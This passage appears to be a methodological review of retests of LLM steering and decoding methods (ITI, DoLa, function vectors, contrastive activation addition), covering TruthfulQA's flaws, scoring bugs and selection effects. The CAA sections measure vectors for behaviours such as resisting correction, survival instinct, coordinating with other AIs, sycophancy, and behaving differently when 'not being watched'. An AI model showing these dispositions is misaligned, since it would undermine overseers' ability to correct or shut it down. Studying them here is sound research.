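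Dividing the gain on another dataset by the original gain would mean little here, because the original gain is so small. ITI gained 4.7 points on Natural Questions and 3.1 on TruthfulQA multiple choice, which would give a surviving share of 1.5. But the version of ITI built from 5% of the questions gained only 0.2 points on TruthfulQA multiple choice, and dividing by that would give a share of more than 20.

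We can't tell from these tests whether the larger gain on written answers transfers to other datasets, because Li and colleagues had the model write answers only on TruthfulQA. Preferring a true answer to a false one on a list is easier than producing the true answer unaided.

### Weaknesses of TruthfulQA

In January 2025, *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that the answers to TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice questions can be guessed without reading the questions. If several options are paraphrases of one another, none of them can be the single right answer, which is often the odd one out. TurnTrout calculated that a simple decision tree using such clues could in theory score 79.6%.

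These tricks work only when the model sees all the options at once. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* points out that the benchmark's original code didn't show the model a list of options, but scored the probability of each answer. Li and colleagues scored answers the same way, and their generation test has no options, so this flaw can't explain ITI's gains.

The creators responded with a new version that pairs each question with one true and one false answer. This version also contains clues to which answer is true. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on half of the dataset, showing it only the answers. It then picked the true answer 83% of the time on the other half. Some of this accuracy may come from ordinary knowledge, because a model can recognise many of the false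 answers as false without seeing the question.

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to separate true answers from false ones based on only six features of their wording, including length, hedging and negations. The classifier could not use factual knowledge, yet it was 68.9% accurate. Negation provides most of the signal. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

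This pattern could affect ITI more seriously than the guessing tricks, because ITI builds its truthful direction from TruthfulQA's true and false answers. Part of the direction may represent a style of answering rather than truth, such as opening with "No" or "There is no". Answers in that style would often be correct on TruthfulQA, where many questions rest on a false premise. Cross-validation wouldn't expose the problem, since both halves of the dataset share the pattern.

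The gains on Natural Questions and TriviaQA are some evidence against a purely stylistic explanation, because a habit of negation does little to help a model choose between two names or dates. However, GPT-4's false answers may also have a recognisable style. A more direct test would rebuild the direction from the cleaned dataset that Namjoo and colleagues released, which keeps 476 of the 790 pairs. The wording classifier's accuracy on that dataset is only 52.2%.

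### Newer models and free-form answers

Later tests found gains on some models and almost none on others. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) used ITI as a baseline. ITI raised the true×informative score from 36.9% to 47.3% on Mistral-7B and from 43.0% to 53.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. Informativeness fell by only about 2 points on each, so abstention can't account for much of the gain. On Qwen2.5-7B the score hardly moved, from 64.8% to 65.0%. That model was already truthful 78% of the time, which left less room to improve. But a high starting score doesn't explain every small gain, since Falcon-7B started lowest, at 29.1%, and gained only 3.7 points. In *LANCET* (2026), ITI gained 2.3 and 3.4 points on two other models.

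Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found no benefit from Inference-Time Intervention on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. True answers rose from 66% to 68%, but informative answers fell from 69% to 65%, and answers that were both fell from 59% to 56%. Sun used a reimplementation of the method, tried only three intervention strengths and tested on 100 questions, so Sun could have missed a real gain of several points.

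The choice of judge also makes scores hard to compare between papers. In *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026), GPT-5.1 rated the answers of LLaMA2-7B-Chat under ITI as 57.6% truthful but only 27.8% informative. In Li and colleagues' main results, no model scored below 80% on informativeness.

The most worrying result comes from SimpleQA, where the model has to write short factual answers. Nguyen's *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, an article on a personal website, tests ITI on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 6.3 points, but on SimpleQA the model stopped answering and hedged instead. A control that steered randomly chosen heads indicated that the truthful directions themselves were responsible. Steering only the first three tokens of each answer preserved 90% of the multiple-choice gain and reduced the hedging, but didn't solve the accuracy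 problem. Nguyen concludes that the directions represent uncertainty more than factual recall. This is one informal study of one model, but it tests written answers, which the original transfer experiments left out.

ITI can also lead a model to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise decline to answer. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, give an example in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to name the villain of the film *Gremlins*, but named the wrong character with ITI. They chose the example to show the advantages of their own method, so it is little evidence of how often this happens.

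## DoLa: a decoding method retested on ten models

DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) is also meant to make a model's answers more truthful, but unlike ITI, it doesn't use labelled answers to build a steering direction. It leaves the model's weights and activations alone and changes only the last step, where the model turns activations into next-token probabilities. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, reported large gains on TruthfulQA for four sizes of LLaMA. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, retested the method on ten models and found that a flawed scoring rule had roughly doubled one of the gains on LLaMA-7B, and that DoLa did little or nothing for most of the other models.

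### How DoLa works

A model normally computes its next-token probabilities from the hidden state of its last layer. Applying the same calculation to an earlier layer's hidden state, a technique called the logit lens, gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there.

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State. The wrong answer, Seattle, has a similar probability at every layer, while the right one, Olympia, becomes more probable in the higher layers. DoLa therefore favours tokens whose probability has risen. At each step it compares the last layer N with a set of earlier candidate layers, and picks the candidate M whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's. It then gives each token x the score:

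F(x) = log q_N(x) − log q_M(x)

Here q_N and q_M are a token's probabilities at the last layer and the earlier layer. Suppose the last layer gives Seattle 40% and Olympia 30%, and the earlier layer gives them 40% and 5%. Seattle scores log(40/40) = 0, and Olympia scores higher, at log(30/5) = 1.8. The softmax function then converts the scores of all tokens into probabilities that add up to 1.

A very unlikely token could get a high score just by rising from one in a million to one in a thousand. To prevent this, DoLa discards any token whose last-layer probability is below a fraction α of the most likely token's. (This α is a threshold, not a steering strength.)

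The method has two adjustable parts, the candidate layers and the threshold. Chuang and colleagues took the threshold, α = 0.1, from earlier work. They divided each model's layers into two to four groups and chose a group by two-fold validation. The highest layers did best on both halves of TruthfulQA. Selection can't have inflated the results much, because even if they had picked the higher-scoring of two equally good groups on all 817 questions, the formula for the selection effect gives an overstatement of at most 1 point.

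### The original gains

Chuang and colleagues used three multiple-choice metrics. MC1, which Li and colleagues also reported for ITI, is the model's accuracy when its most probable answer is taken as its choice. MC2 is the true answers' share of the total probability given to all listed answers. MC3 measures whether true answers rank above false ones. On LLaMA-7B, DoLa raised MC1 from 25.6% to 32.2%, MC2 from 40.6% to 63.8% and MC3 from 19.2% to 32.1%.

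On the three larger LLaMA models, MC2 rose by 13 to 22 points while MC1 changed by about a point in either direction. This is odd, because a model that puts so much more probability on true answers would normally pick the best one more often too.

DoLa also improved written answers. The true×informative score rose by 12 to 17 points across the four models, and informativeness stayed above 90%.

### Adding up the wrong numbers

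Researchers normally score a multiple-choice answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Chuang and colleagues instead added up the raw scores F, without applying softmax. They did this only on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test, and explained in an appendix that it gave better results there.

Da Silva and colleagues found that the raw scores were positive, so each extra token raised an answer's total and longer answers had an advantage. Log-probabilities, by contrast, are never above zero, so each extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged.

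In this invented example, every word is one token, and softmax lowers each token's score by 4:

| Answer | Tokens | Raw score per token | Raw total | Log-probability per token | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad luck" (false) | 2 | 3 | 6 | −1 | −2 |
| "The mirror breaks into pieces" (true) | 5 | 2 | 10 | −2 | −10 |

The true answer scores higher under the raw rule only because it is longer. MC2 exaggerates the difference because it converts the totals back into probabilities. The true answer gets 98% of the total probability under the raw rule and less than 0.1% under the correct one.

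In the retest, applying softmax lowered DoLa's MC2 score on LLaMA-7B from 63.8% to 52.0%. The original paper's appendix had reported nearly the same score, 52.2%.

Original gain: 63.8 − 40.6 = 23.2 points. Corrected gain: 52.0 − 40.6 = 11.4 points.
Surviving share: 11.4 / 23.2 = 0.49

The ratio is meaningful despite the scoring change, because the unmodified model's 40.6% was already based on log-probabilities and the correction scores DoLa the same way. MC1 barely changed, falling from 32.2% to 31.8%.

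Even the corrected gain depends on the threshold. Da Silva and colleagues got an MC2 of 52.0% with α = 0, which discards no tokens. At the published value of 0.1, with the same candidate layers, MC2 was 44.1%, a surviving share of only 0.15, and MC1 was no better than the unmodified model's. The original corrected scores are within 0.2 points of the retest's α = 0 results on all three metrics, so Chuang and colleagues probably ran this test without a threshold, although their paper gives 0.1.

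Da Silva and colleagues also showed that length bias alone could produce the original gain. They took the unmodified LLaMA-7B, shifted its raw outputs so that all were positive, added 20 to each, and summed them without softmax. This raised MC2 to 61.5% without any contrast between layers, compared with 61.8% for their own run of DoLa under the raw rule. MC1 rose to 31.8%, the same score as corrected DoLa. A 6-point gain on MC1 therefore doesn't require better use of the model's knowledge.

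Standard scoring is also biased by answer length. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* explains that summed log-probabilities tend to penalise longer answers, and that dividing by length often over-corrects. But the comparison between DoLa and the unmodified model is at least consistent when both use the same scoring rule.

The uncorrected rule may still be in use. *LayerCake* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports MC2 scores for DoLa of 64.2% with Llama 2 7B and 64.6% with Llama 3 8B. Da Silva and colleagues got 62.4% and 63.4% for these models without softmax, but 43.9% and 48.8% with it.

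### Results on ten models

The original paper had little evidence from outside the LLaMA family. In tests reported in the appendices, DoLa raised the true×informative score of MPT-7B from 26.6% to 46.0% but didn't help GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model.

Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models with corrected scoring. They also used the news portion of FACTOR, a benchmark which tests whether a model gives the correct continuation of a passage a higher probability than several false ones. The table shows percentages without and with DoLa.

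| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
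| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

The retest reproduced the full FACTOR gain on LLaMA-7B, at 4.1 points compared with 3.7 in the original paper. On the other models, FACTOR accuracy changed by at most about a point, except on Pythia, which lost 3 points despite its large gain on TruthfulQA.

These results are poor even though the tuning favoured DoLa. For each model, Da Silva and colleagues tried four groups of layers and then five more thresholds, and reported the setting with the best MC1 or FACTOR score on the test questions themselves. Choosing the best of nine equally good settings on 817 questions would add 1 or 2 points to MC1 by chance, on average. MC1 still rose on only two of the ten models and fell on three.

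The tuning didn't favour MC2 as it did MC1, which explains most of the 17-point loss in MC2 on Qwen 2 72B. The setting with the best MC1 score used a threshold of 0.5. With the same layers and a threshold of 0.1, MC2 was 59.7%, only 3 points below the unmodified model.

The search may also have missed gains on some of the small models, because Da Silva and colleagues chose the layers with the threshold α fixed at 0.1 and only then varied α. LLaMA-7B did best with the upper half of its layers as candidates and α = 0, but they didn't report this combination for any of the other small models. They tested most of those at α = 0 with all layers as candidates. At α = 0.1, though, the choice of layers made little difference.

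An appendix adds to the uncertainty about the Qwen 2 7B result by giving the unmodified model's MC1 score as 35.5% instead of 39%, which would turn DoLa's 2-point loss into a 2-point gain. The lower score is probably a copying error, because the appendix's baseline scores match one of the model's DoLa results to four decimal places on all three metrics.

Da Silva and colleagues didn't retest the 12-to-17-point gain on written answers, because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 judges the test requires. The scoring flaw can't have caused that gain, because the model writes its answers by picking the top token at each step, and softmax doesn't change the order of the tokens. It remains unclear whether the gain extends to newer models.

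### Why the contrast often does nothing

DoLa assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually across layers, so that predictions from earlier layers are plausible but less factual. Da Silva and colleagues tested this assumption by tracking the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both stayed low and then rose abruptly, starting at the same layer.

The formula shows why this matters. DoLa's preference for a right token r over a wrong token w is:

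F(r) − F(w) = [log q_N(r) − log q_N(w)] − [log q_M(r) − log q_M(w)]

If both tokens are about equally improbable at the earlier layer, the second bracket is close to zero. That leaves the unmodified model's preference, so DoLa picks the same answer as that model. This is consistent with the identical scores on Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo.

The simultaneous rise doesn't explain why DoLa helped LLaMA-7B and Pythia, because Da Silva and colleagues report it in those two models too. They also looked for a cause in the models' architectures but found no clear pattern. They suspected the second stage of training that many recent models go through, but OLMo already had the abrupt rise after 100 billion tokens, long before its second stage.

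*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps DoLa's framework but uses the model's attention patterns to choose the earlier layer. On FACTOR, this method often beat the unmodified model and did about as well as DoLa, or sometimes better.

### Function vectors and task vectors

Da Silva and colleagues also retested two methods meant to replace the examples in a prompt with a vector. Given a few pairs such as "France: Paris", a model can often work out the task and name the capital of another country. A task vector is the hidden state at one layer after the model has read such examples. Researchers substitute it for the hidden state of a prompt without examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads. Researchers add it to the hidden state rather than replacing that state.

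The tests covered up to 36 models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and 11 simple tasks such as translation, antonyms and capitals. The results show how well a vector method carries over between models, although these aren't safety tasks. The table gives the percentage of model-and-task combinations in which the vector reached a given fraction of the model's accuracy with five examples.

| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
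|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, full search | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

The full search tried eight head counts, eight strengths and every layer, which is up to 2,048 settings for a 32-layer model. It scored them all on the same 50 word pairs. If these settings were equally good, with a true accuracy of 50% and a correlation of 0.8, the best would score about 11 points too high. Most settings are probably well below the best, so the real bias should be smaller, but some of the improvement over the default settings is probably luck. The failures are more convincing because luck tends to raise the best score, yet in 24% of combinations it was still less than half of the five-example accuracy.

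The best settings also varied widely. For naming capitals, two of GPT-J's 448 heads were nearly enough, while Mistral 7B v0.3 needed at least 128 of its 1,024 and kept improving up to 512. This is evidence against the assumption behind function vectors that a few heads carry the information about the task.

Later work also found that success depends on the model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports working function vectors on Qwen3 models but none on Gemma 3. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports more favourable results across 12 tasks and six models. Function vectors at the best layer and strength raised accuracy by an average of 25 to 41 points over prompts without examples, and almost never lowered it. But they worked best on tasks that the model could already do fairly well without examples, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87.

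The format of the examples matters too. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares function vectors with concept vectors, which use a different set of attention heads. When the researchers built both from French or multiple-choice prompts and applied them to open-ended English prompts, concept vectors had smaller but more stable effects than function vectors.

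## Contrastive activation addition: from multiple-choice questions to written answers

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) builds a steering vector from multiple-choice questions, in the hope that the vector will also change what a model writes in ordinary conversation. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023; cited in some later papers as Rimsky et al., 2024) reported that CAA changed both multiple-choice and written answers as intended for seven behaviours. They chose the layer using the same questions that produced their multiple-choice results, but this probably inflated the gains very little. The bigger problems are that multiple-choice scores predict written answers poorly, and that the averages hide many questions on which steering pushes the model the wrong way.

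### How CAA builds a vector

Each training question has two answers, A and B, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. For example, a question about corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and the options are yes and no.

The researchers run each question through the model twice, once with each answer letter added at the end, and record the activations at that letter. The steering vector is the usual average difference, taken over 290 to 1,000 questions, depending on the behaviour. Since the two prompts differ only in that letter, whatever they have in common should cancel out. The researchers then add the vector to the residual stream at every token after the user's prompt.

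### The original results

Panickssery and colleagues tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. For the multiple-choice test, they measured the average probability the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, over 50 questions they hadn't used to build the vector. For written answers, they removed the options or wrote new questions, and had GPT-4 rate from 0 to 10 how strongly each answer showed the behaviour.

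The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model at steering strengths of −1, 0 and +1.

| Behaviour | Multiple choice (%) | Written answers (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 15, 30, 75 | 0.58, 0.26, 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 20, 64, 91 | 2.30, 2.82, 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 39, 81, 90 | 2.60, 3.28, 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 40, 75, 73 | 0.20, 1.65, 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 27, 34, 62 | 4.28, 4.75, 5.66 |
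| Sycophancy | 54, 69, 62 | 0.26, 0.58, 1.26 |
| Refusal | 42, 74, 89 | 4.60, 4.62, 4.62 |

Myopic reward means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. A high written score for survival instinct means, despite the name, that the model accepts being switched off.

The multiple-choice and written results already differ here, and neither test consistently shows the larger effect. Adding the refusal vector raised the multiple-choice score by 15 points but didn't change the written score. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score by 7 points, yet the written answers became more sycophantic. For myopic reward, the multiple-choice score hardly changed while the written score more than doubled. Panickssery and colleagues report that all seven behaviours moved in the intended direction in writing, but they also tested other steering strengths. They limited the range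 after GPT-4 and human readers found that stronger steering made the text worse.

### Choosing the layer on the test questions

To choose a layer, Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer at strengths of −1 and +1 and measured the effect on the 50 test questions. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the smaller model. They had not used these questions to build the vector, but they did use them to choose the layer, so the multiple-choice results could contain a selection effect.

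Choosing the best layer can't have overstated the effect by much. The difference between adding and subtracting the vector averages 44 points across the seven behaviours. The researchers used one layer for all seven, so the choice was based on 350 questions. Even if all 32 layers were equally good and their results had a correlation of 0.8, the formula for the selection effect would give an overstatement of only about 2 to 4 points.

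Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, retested the choice of layer using separate validation data and also selected layer 13 for Llama 2 7B Chat. They split each of 40 datasets into 40% for building the vector, 10% for validation and 50% for testing. When they repeated the search on the datasets where steering worked worst, the best layer was the same for almost all of them.

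Some newer work keeps the original multiple-choice format but uses separate questions for choosing settings and for testing. For example, *Kernelized Activation Steering*, which proposes a competing method, reports 2026 experiments that use 50 questions for validation and another 50 for testing. This removes the selection effect, but an average over 50 questions can still have a standard error of up to 7 points.

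### Questions that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues also measured the effect of steering on each question separately. They took the logit (the raw score before softmax) of the answer showing the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer. They did this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the differences. The slope, which they call steerability, is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect.

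On several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope, which an average can obscure. For example, if steering raises the logit difference by 3 on half the questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average effect is still +1.

A negative slope doesn't necessarily mean that the model changes its answer, because the measure counts even tiny movements. But a vector unrelated to the behaviour would probably push about half the questions each way, so a figure close to 50% suggests that the vector has little consistent connection with the behaviour. Tan and colleagues chose the layer on separate data, so these failures don't come from selection.

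### Steering towards a letter

Part of the variation between questions depends on whether the answer showing the behaviour is labelled A or B. Tan and colleagues randomised the letters when building their vectors, so that each stood for the behaviour half the time, but this didn't remove the bias. On one corrigibility dataset the model was still easier to steer when the corrigible answer was B, and on a self-awareness dataset it was easier when the answer showing the behaviour was A. On some datasets, such biases explained much of the variation between questions.

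Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, more directly separated the effect of an answer's letter from the effect of its meaning. They built vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then changed which letter stood for which meaning in the test. With the original letters, steering increased the model's preference for the target answer by 4.63 on a log-probability scale. Under the five other assignments, steering still shifted preference towards the target's old letter by 3.00 to 4.13. The shift towards the target meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, so steering sometimes moved the model away from the intended answer.

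This test is harsher than the one the original method faces, because each meaning kept the same letter throughout training. The effect also appeared mainly in later layers, and in this experiment Gao and colleagues tested only layers deeper than the one Panickssery and colleagues used. On another dataset, about moral judgements, steering followed the meaning more than the letter. The experiment still shows that a vector can do very well on a multiple-choice test by encoding something about the test's format.

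### Changed prompts

A vector also has to work when the user or the operator adds instructions. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding sentences that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans." They put these in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model.

Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompt generally stayed easy to steer when the prompt changed. The rank correlation between the two conditions was 0.89 for Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it doesn't show how much of the effect remained. On average the effect was weaker with changed prompts, especially for Qwen.

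Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for safety, because an operator is most likely to need steering when a prompt has made the model behave unusually.

### Why some behaviours are hard to steer

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the training data. They tested CAA on 36 datasets of the same kind with Llama 2 7B Chat, building each vector from 250 examples and testing it on 500 others. They steered at layer 13, a choice taken from earlier work, and mostly used a strength of 1. Steering moved the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

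Steering was more reliable when the training examples agreed in direction. Each pair of prompts gives its own activation difference, and the steering vector v is the average of these. Let θ be the angle between one pair's difference and v. If all the differences have the same length L, then:

(length of v) / L = average of cos θ

If every difference points the same way, the average cosine is 1 and v is as long as the individual differences. If they point in many directions, they largely cancel and v is short. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends this work, Braun (2025) found that the individual differences were about twice as long as v on the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long on the least steerable. By the formula, these ratios correspond to typical angles of about 60 degrees and more than 75 degrees.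 The angles are approximate because the lengths vary somewhat within each dataset.

Steering was also more reliable when activations from the two kinds of answer formed clusters with little overlap along the steering vector. Researchers can calculate both measures from the training data before running any steering test.

Better training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun and colleagues tried seven versions, some with added instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions but performed about equally well. In the thesis, each version steered the model the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of questions. Braun concludes that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction in the model, so no fixed vector can steer them reliably. However, the evidence is a correlation in one model on multiple-choice questions, and in the thesis Braun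 describes steering of written text as understudied.

### Four properties of a good evaluation

Steering only has to change one token in a multiple-choice test, but *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that steering in real use has to hold across a whole response.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argue that a good evaluation should have four properties:

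- It tests open-ended text, since that is where people will use the model.
- It takes account of the model's confidence in its words.
- Its scores are comparable across behaviours.
- It compares the steered model with an informative baseline.

They show why confidence needs to be measured, using a question about whether to take a new car now or wait a year for a better one. A model steered towards myopia wrote that it would choose the "latter" option and wait. But it had given "latter" and "immediate" the same probability, 39%, so another sample could easily have produced the opposite choice. Without steering, "immediate" wasn't among the ten most probable words.

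Pres and colleagues' main test used 50 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours: truthfulness, myopia and corrigibility. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one continuation that matched the behaviour and one that opposed it. The researchers then measured how steering changed the rescaled log-likelihood that Llama 2 7B Chat gave to each continuation. A successful vector should make matching continuations more likely and opposing ones less likely.

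The table shows the average changes for the half of each group where the unsteered model's preference was weakest. The last column is the resulting change in the gap between the two groups. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) is included for comparison.

| Intervention | Matching texts | Opposing texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI for truthfulness | +0.06 | −0.07 | +0.13 |
| Hallucination vector, subtracted | +0.02 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
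| Hallucination vector, added | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Corrigibility vector, added | 0.00 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| Myopia vector, added | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Sycophancy vector, added | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.02 |

The effect on corrigibility was small and inconsistent, and it disappeared when the researchers included three quarters of the texts instead of half. Myopia steering made both kinds of text less likely. The sycophancy test used truthful and hallucinated sentences, so its result suggests that the sycophancy vector has almost no effect on truthfulness, but it doesn't show whether the vector makes a model more sycophantic.

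Pres and colleagues conclude that CAA works less well than its developers reported, but their test has weaknesses. They used layer 13 and a steering strength of 2 for every behaviour, so another setting might have done better on open-ended text. They also scored sentences that GPT-4 wrote and Llama might never produce. Steering could make Llama more corrigible in its own words without making GPT-4's wording more likely. GPT-4's ratings of Llama's actual answers are more direct evidence, and in the original paper these ratings rose from 2.82 to 4.70 for corrigibility.

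Pres and colleagues also give an example in which corrigibility steering worked on a multiple-choice question but failed when they removed the options. The question asked the model to authorise a change to a more formal tone. Panickssery and colleagues asked nearly the same question, using the same model, layer and strength, and show a written answer in which the model authorises the change. The difference may be due to a system prompt that Pres and colleagues added, which told the model never to let users change it. It may also be due to chance, since each paper shows only one answer.

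### Rating what the model writes

Two newer studies rated the steered model's written answers. Gao and colleagues applied the published CAA vectors for three behaviours to both sizes of Llama 2 Chat. Three language models rated 918 answers, and people checked a sample of 180 without knowing which had been steered. Gao and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores and written answers can lead to different conclusions about steering, which agrees with the original table.

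Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, most clearly separates the effect of selecting settings from the effect of a mismatched test. Raj steered four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the original seven behaviours, choosing the layer and strength on validation questions while limiting how much accuracy the model could lose on three general benchmarks, including MMLU. Raj then fixed the settings and tested them on new multiple-choice questions. The effects on validation and test data had a rank correlation of 0.945, so settings that looked strong during tuning generally stayed strong. As with changed prompts, a high correlation doesn't rule out a modest loss across all settings.

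Selection seems to have affected whether settings stayed within the accuracy limit more than how well they steered. When Raj allowed a loss of at most 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both steered successfully and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a 3-point limit, 72.7% did. Each benchmark had at most 1,500 questions. If steering changes whether the model is right on 4% of them, the uncertainty in the measured loss is about 1 point either way, as large as the stricter limit, so some settings probably passed the first time by luck.

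Even with settings chosen this carefully, Raj found that the effects on sycophancy, refusal and hallucination transferred unevenly to open-ended written answers. The steering effects had generally held up on new multiple-choice questions, so the difference between the two kinds of test is a more likely cause than how the settings were selected.

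## Steering strength chosen on separate questions

In one comparison on three models, a better steering vector kept about nine-tenths of its advantage when the researchers chose the settings on separate questions instead of the test questions. Related studies that also used separate questions suggest that weak controls, selective reporting and changed prompts can matter more than which questions are used to choose the settings.

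### How researchers choose the strength

Recent papers differ in whether they choose steering settings on separate questions. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) searches a grid of layers and strengths and reports the best score on the test questions. Panickssery and colleagues chose their layer in a similar way for contrastive activation addition (CAA). Cui and Chen and Raj choose settings on validation questions, and Li and colleagues combined a small tuning set with cross-validation.

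AxBench, a large benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether steering can bring a given concept into a model's answers. For each concept, it uses five instructions to choose the steering strength and five others to score the method. Five instructions are too few to choose the strength reliably, but a lucky result on them doesn't inflate the final score.

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter procedure in *FaithSteer-BENCH*. They choose one strength for each method and model on calibration questions, then use it for all eight behaviours they test. Sharing a strength can lower scores even if luck played no part in the tuning, because different behaviours may need different strengths. With the shared strength, one type of vector lowered the average probability of the target answer on Llama-2-7B-Chat's hallucination questions from 59% to 36%. The difference in scores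 between a strength tuned for each task and a shared one is therefore a poor measure of how much selection inflated the tuned score.

### The same comparison with and without held-out tuning

Ye and colleagues ask which activations make the best steering vector. To make a model use many emojis, for example, a researcher could take a prompt that asks for emojis and poses a question, and read the activations at its last token, just before the model would answer. This is the prompt-only source. The researcher could also use the answer-only source, which averages the activations over all the tokens of a finished answer full of emojis.

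The experiments cover three models and 20 targets, such as mentioning cats, sounding angry or refusing every request. Each steering vector comes from 16 examples, and each target has 70 to 100 separate test questions that don't mention the target. A fourth model judges whether each answer shows the target and is still readable, so an answer that just repeats "cat" fails.

For each vector, Ye and colleagues search over the layer they read activations from, the layer they steer at, and the steering strength. For most types of vector, they try four depths for each of the two layers, which gives 16 combinations before they vary the strength. They report the best score from this grid in their main results. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the prompt-only source succeeded 33.6% of the time and the answer-only source 11.9%.

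An appendix repeats the comparison on five random splits of the questions. For each target and type of vector, Ye and colleagues choose both layers and the strength on the validation questions alone, then score that setting on the test questions. For Llama, the calculation is:

Reported gain: 33.6 − 11.9 = 21.7 points. Held-out gain: 19.8 points.
Surviving share: 19.8 / 21.7 = 0.91

The table gives all gains in percentage points over the answer-only source. The hybrid source is a prompt with an instruction, three worked examples and an answer that stops just before the target.

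| Model | Source | Best of grid | Held-out | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt-only | 21.7 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hybrid | 27.0 | 25.3 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompt-only | 31.3 | 28.7 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hybrid | 44.7 | 41.4 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompt-only | 30.5 | 28.1 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Hybrid | 34.4 | 32.0 | 0.93 |

All six gains shrank, by between 1.7 and 3.3 points. These losses are small compared with the uncertainty, since the interval around each held-out gain includes the original gain. For prompt-only on Llama, the interval runs from 14.7 to 24.9 points, and the original gain was 21.7. The rows also share test questions and answer-only baselines, so the six results aren't independent.

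The losses are about the size the selection-effect formula suggests. With 100 equally good settings, 100 questions, a true success rate of 50% and a correlation of 0.8 between the settings' scores, the best score would be 5.6 points too high on average. Averaging over 20 targets wouldn't reduce this bias if the researchers chose the best setting separately for each target. In practice, many of the settings are probably much worse than the best, which makes the bias smaller.

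Part of the bias also cancels in this comparison, because Ye and colleagues tuned both sources on the same grid. If selection added 4 points to the prompt-only score and 2 to the answer-only score, removing it from both would reduce the gain by only 2 points. The prompt-only gain over the unsteered model would fall by all 4. If the unsteered Llama almost never shows the targets, that gain is about 33.6 points, and the surviving share would be 0.88.

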